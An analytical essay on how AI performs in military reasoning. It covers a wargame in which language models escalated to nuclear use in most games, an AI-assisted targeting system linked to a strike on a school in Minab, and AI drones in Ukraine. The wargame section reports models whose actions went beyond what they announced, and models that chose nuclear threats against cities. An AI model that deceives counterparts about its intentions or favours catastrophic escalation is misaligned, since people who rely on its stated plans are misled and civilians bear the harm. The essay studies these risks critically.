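Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. A side won by gaining a five-point lead in territory or by being ahead when time ran out. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15% risk of an accident that made them more extreme than the model had intended.

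| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline | Total | Forecasts close to the opponent's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 | 51% |

The models that forecast better also won more games, as we would expect if reasoning mattered. But with only three models, the rankings by forecasting and by wins would match by chance one time in six, and a player with an even chance of winning each game would win at least eight of 12 about 19% of the time.

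The effect of deadlines is harder to attribute to chance. All six of GPT-5.2's wins came in its eight games with deadlines, which would happen only about 3% of the time if deadlines made no difference. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back, and its opponents learned to expect that. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 and forecast that GPT-5.2 would at most stage a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy major cities and won outright. Claude had learned from an accurate record that no longer predicted its opponent's behavior, much as Israel had in 1973. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

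The models also missed patterns they could have exploited. When Claude chose a low-level action, it matched its announcement 84% of the time. In the middle range, from a nuclear demonstration to a limited nuclear strike, it went further than announced 70% of the time. Its opponents could see its recent announcements and actions but didn't adjust. Gemini was unpredictable, with actions that matched its announcements only half the time, but it still lost twice as many games as it won.

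### What the rules decided

Each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so the more restrained side lost ground almost automatically. The heaviest nuclear threats counted in full only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but dead civilians, horrified allies and lost elections did not affect the score.

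The rules of the games help explain some of the most alarming results. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Under the rules, a side gained by escalating against an opponent who held back, while a concession gave up territory. In some scenarios, the models were also told that backing down would look weak and drive allies away. Escalation still wasn't inevitable under these rules, since GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns without either side using a nuclear weapon.

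The designer also decided how much friction the game would have. Three times a model's action resulted in all-out nuclear war, but in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action and the software escalated it as an accident. With a lower accident rate, all-out nuclear war might have happened only once.

A wargame like this can show whether one player predicts another well and which player makes better use of a given set of rules. It can't show that the winning strategy would work in a real crisis, because the designer's scoring rules determine which strategies win. Germany's war games before the 1940 campaign were useful because they were based on the correct assumption that French commanders would react slowly. If the French had reacted quickly, the games would have been dangerously misleading.

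To check what a wargame rewards, researchers could enter a player that doesn't reason, such as a script that always orders a limited nuclear strike. If the script beat the language models, the tournament would be measuring aggression more than reasoning. Payne's tournament included only the three language models, which newer ones have since replaced.

### Models compared with people

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the decisions of teams made up of 214 national security experts with those of teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The decisions broadly agreed but differed significantly in particular actions and strategic tendencies. Payne describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the people, a stronger claim than the one in the paper's own summary.

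When the models simulated discussions within a team, the advisers kept up what the researchers call "a farcical harmony". This is a serious weakness in a planning staff, because an adviser who never disagrees can't catch a leader's mistake. But the study compared what people and models chose, not how well their choices worked, so it doesn't show whether the people or the models would have won.

The board game Diplomacy tests that more directly. Seven players start with roughly equal forces, negotiate in private, and then reveal their moves at the same time, with no dice. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an online league, scored more than twice the average of its human opponents, and ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game. That is a clear advantage in a contest with alliances and broken promises, though some people did better. Cicero combined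 a language model with a separate planning program, so its results don't show how well a language model would do alone.

### Battle plans made by machines

In 2025 the US Air Force ran experiments comparing AI tools with human staff at producing "courses of action", detailed plans for a particular combat problem. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) describes one of them, DASH 2, held in Las Vegas in August. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the AI produced plans about 400 times faster than the staff, but some of its plans wouldn't have worked. A general involved said people would have to check the AI's plans for the foreseeable future.

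DASH 3, which followed in the autumn, tested tools from six developers against planners from the United States, Canada and Britain, according to Indian Defense News' *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners* (2026). The tasks included planning airstrikes, rerouting aircraft after damage to a base, and defending a disabled ship. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* says the human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were workable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were workable.

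The comparison favours the machines because it sets the best of six tools against the human planners as a whole. Even so, the gap between 97% and 48% is a difference in quality as well as speed. People might have made fewer errors with more time. Much of the work is checking fuel, timing and routes, which computers do more reliably than tired people.

The Air Force scored the plans on whether they were feasible and tactically sound, which is an easier test than beating an enemy who responds, so a plan that passed could still be a bad one. Extra plans also add little unless someone can tell which is best. In the 19 minutes a human staff needs, a tool that takes one minute per plan could produce about 18 workable ones, but the commander can usually carry out only one.

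### Targeting in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, software built largely by Palantir that combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data. Hvylya's *1,000 Targets in 24 Hours*, citing The Washington Post, says that Maven, together with Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

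Public accounts of Maven are almost entirely about speed and manpower. Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff* reports that Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel who led Maven's development in one army corps, said it let a staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the people. Maven also ranks targets, which is closer to reasoning because it means judging what matters to the enemy. But the reports don't show whether its rankings were better than those of an experienced staff.

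The speed probably helped at first. One of the Post's sources said it reduced Iran's ability to strike back. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. By July, though, the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). After that, finding targets faster could bring little benefit.

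The political results were poor. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son succeeded him. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that used the Strait of Hormuz. American support for the war was falling, and President Trump acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to his party's defeat in the midterm elections. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

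Nobody knows how the war would have gone without Maven. More Americans might have died in a slower campaign, and it might have achieved even less. But hitting 13,000 targets didn't make Iran's government give in, and there is no sign that hitting them faster would have.

### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab, according to an Associated Press reconstruction (2026). Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media have given higher figures. By late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

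In September, experts working for the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and that it was not hit by a stray missile or by a strike on the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The American government rejected the experts' report. It had earlier said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

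Most of what we know about the cause comes from unnamed officials. According to Air Force Times, they told CNN that Central Command, which ran the campaign, had taken the coordinates from old intelligence that didn't show the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, also citing CNN, reports that the targeting platform had alerts to recheck outdated intelligence, and that people ignored them to save time. The unreleased Pentagon review reportedly also blames reliance on Maven and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, according to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026).

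How much AI contributed is still in dispute. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, and the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts may be true. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude doesn't create targets directly but helps identify points of interest.

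If these accounts are right, better reasoning could have prevented the strike without any new technology. The record was out of date, as Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect in war, but the system displayed warnings about such records. Checking the targets was also feasible. If each of 1,000 targets had needed an hour's work, 125 analysts could have checked them all in one eight-hour day. Planners who had saved weeks of work could have used some of that time for these checks.

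Unchecked errors do more harm when an army acts faster. If one strike in 1,000 hits the wrong building, an army that makes ten times as many strikes will hit ten times as many wrong buildings. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that only copies existing procedures can speed up this kind of error. People also make this kind of error without AI, as in 1988, when the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

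### Measures and counter-measures in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both use AI and adapt quickly. Ukrainian companies supply AI in small add-on modules that recognise targets, help a drone navigate, or steer it over the last stretch of its flight, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. This last function is valuable because jamming often cuts the drone's radio link to its pilot.

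Russia found a simpler answer to jamming. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Russian developers were working on machine vision but also began building drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, so the pilot needs no radio link. Wire-guided weapons are decades old, but these drones caused Ukrainian forces serious new problems. A side can therefore lose much of the benefit of better AI even if its opponent never copies or defeats that AI.

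Nobody seems to have measured how long an AI-based advantage lasts in Ukraine, but some reports indicate how quickly the technology is changing. A new product can go from prototype to the front within weeks, according to an article quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*. Ukraine began using human-piloted drones to intercept Russia's long-range attack drones in August 2025. From November, interceptors with AI guidance made dozens of strikes, Maria Varenikova wrote in a New York Times report that JL (2026) reposted, though Russia has launched thousands of attack drones. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports that both armies now have drones that lock on to a target and follow it.

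A short-lived advantage can still be worth having if new ones arrive often enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that one side introduces a useful device every 12 weeks and the enemy takes four weeks to counter each one. That side then has an advantage a third of the time. If AI cuts the development time to six weeks, the share rises to two thirds. But if the enemy also uses AI and finds a counter in two weeks, the share falls back to a third, so faster engineering helps only the side that speeds up more.

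On the ground, drones have mostly helped the defender. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) explains that drones let each army spot and hit any force that gathers in the open, so advancing a hundred metres can take days or weeks of preparation. The Council on Foreign Relations credits Ukraine's drones with reversing Russia's momentum. Both accounts could be right, because drones can stop an attack without making a counter-attack possible.

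AI seems to have played only a small part in this so far. Even in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian air bases, AI mainly kept the drones stable in flight and helped their operators, and didn't choose the targets, according to the head of a Ukrainian drone organisation who spoke to Euromaidan Press.

### Whether these wars test the claim

One reading of the two wars is that tactical speed doesn't bring strategic success. The United States had faster targeting and far stronger forces than Iran, but nine months later it still hadn't got what it wanted. This is weak evidence against the view that a superior reasoner would win through technology, speed and numbers, at least when winning requires another government to give in. It is weak because that view concerns AI that speeds up research, production and planning together, while Maven mostly sped up one part of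 a campaign.

The other reading is that present systems are too narrow or too new to test what superior reasoning can do. Maven finds and ranks targets, and the Ukrainian modules guide drones. People decided to attack Iran, chose the aims and judged what would make its government yield, and carrying out those decisions faster doesn't improve them.

On the value of better reasoning, the second reading fits the evidence better, because accounts of both wars describe people making the decisions where strategic judgement matters most. But this also means that people who think superior reasoning is decisive can't cite the wars as support. Nor does this reading justify commanders' claims about the systems they already have. In March Admiral Cooper said that AI tools helped American leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". There is plenty of evidence for the increase in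 speed, but hardly any that the decisions were smarter.
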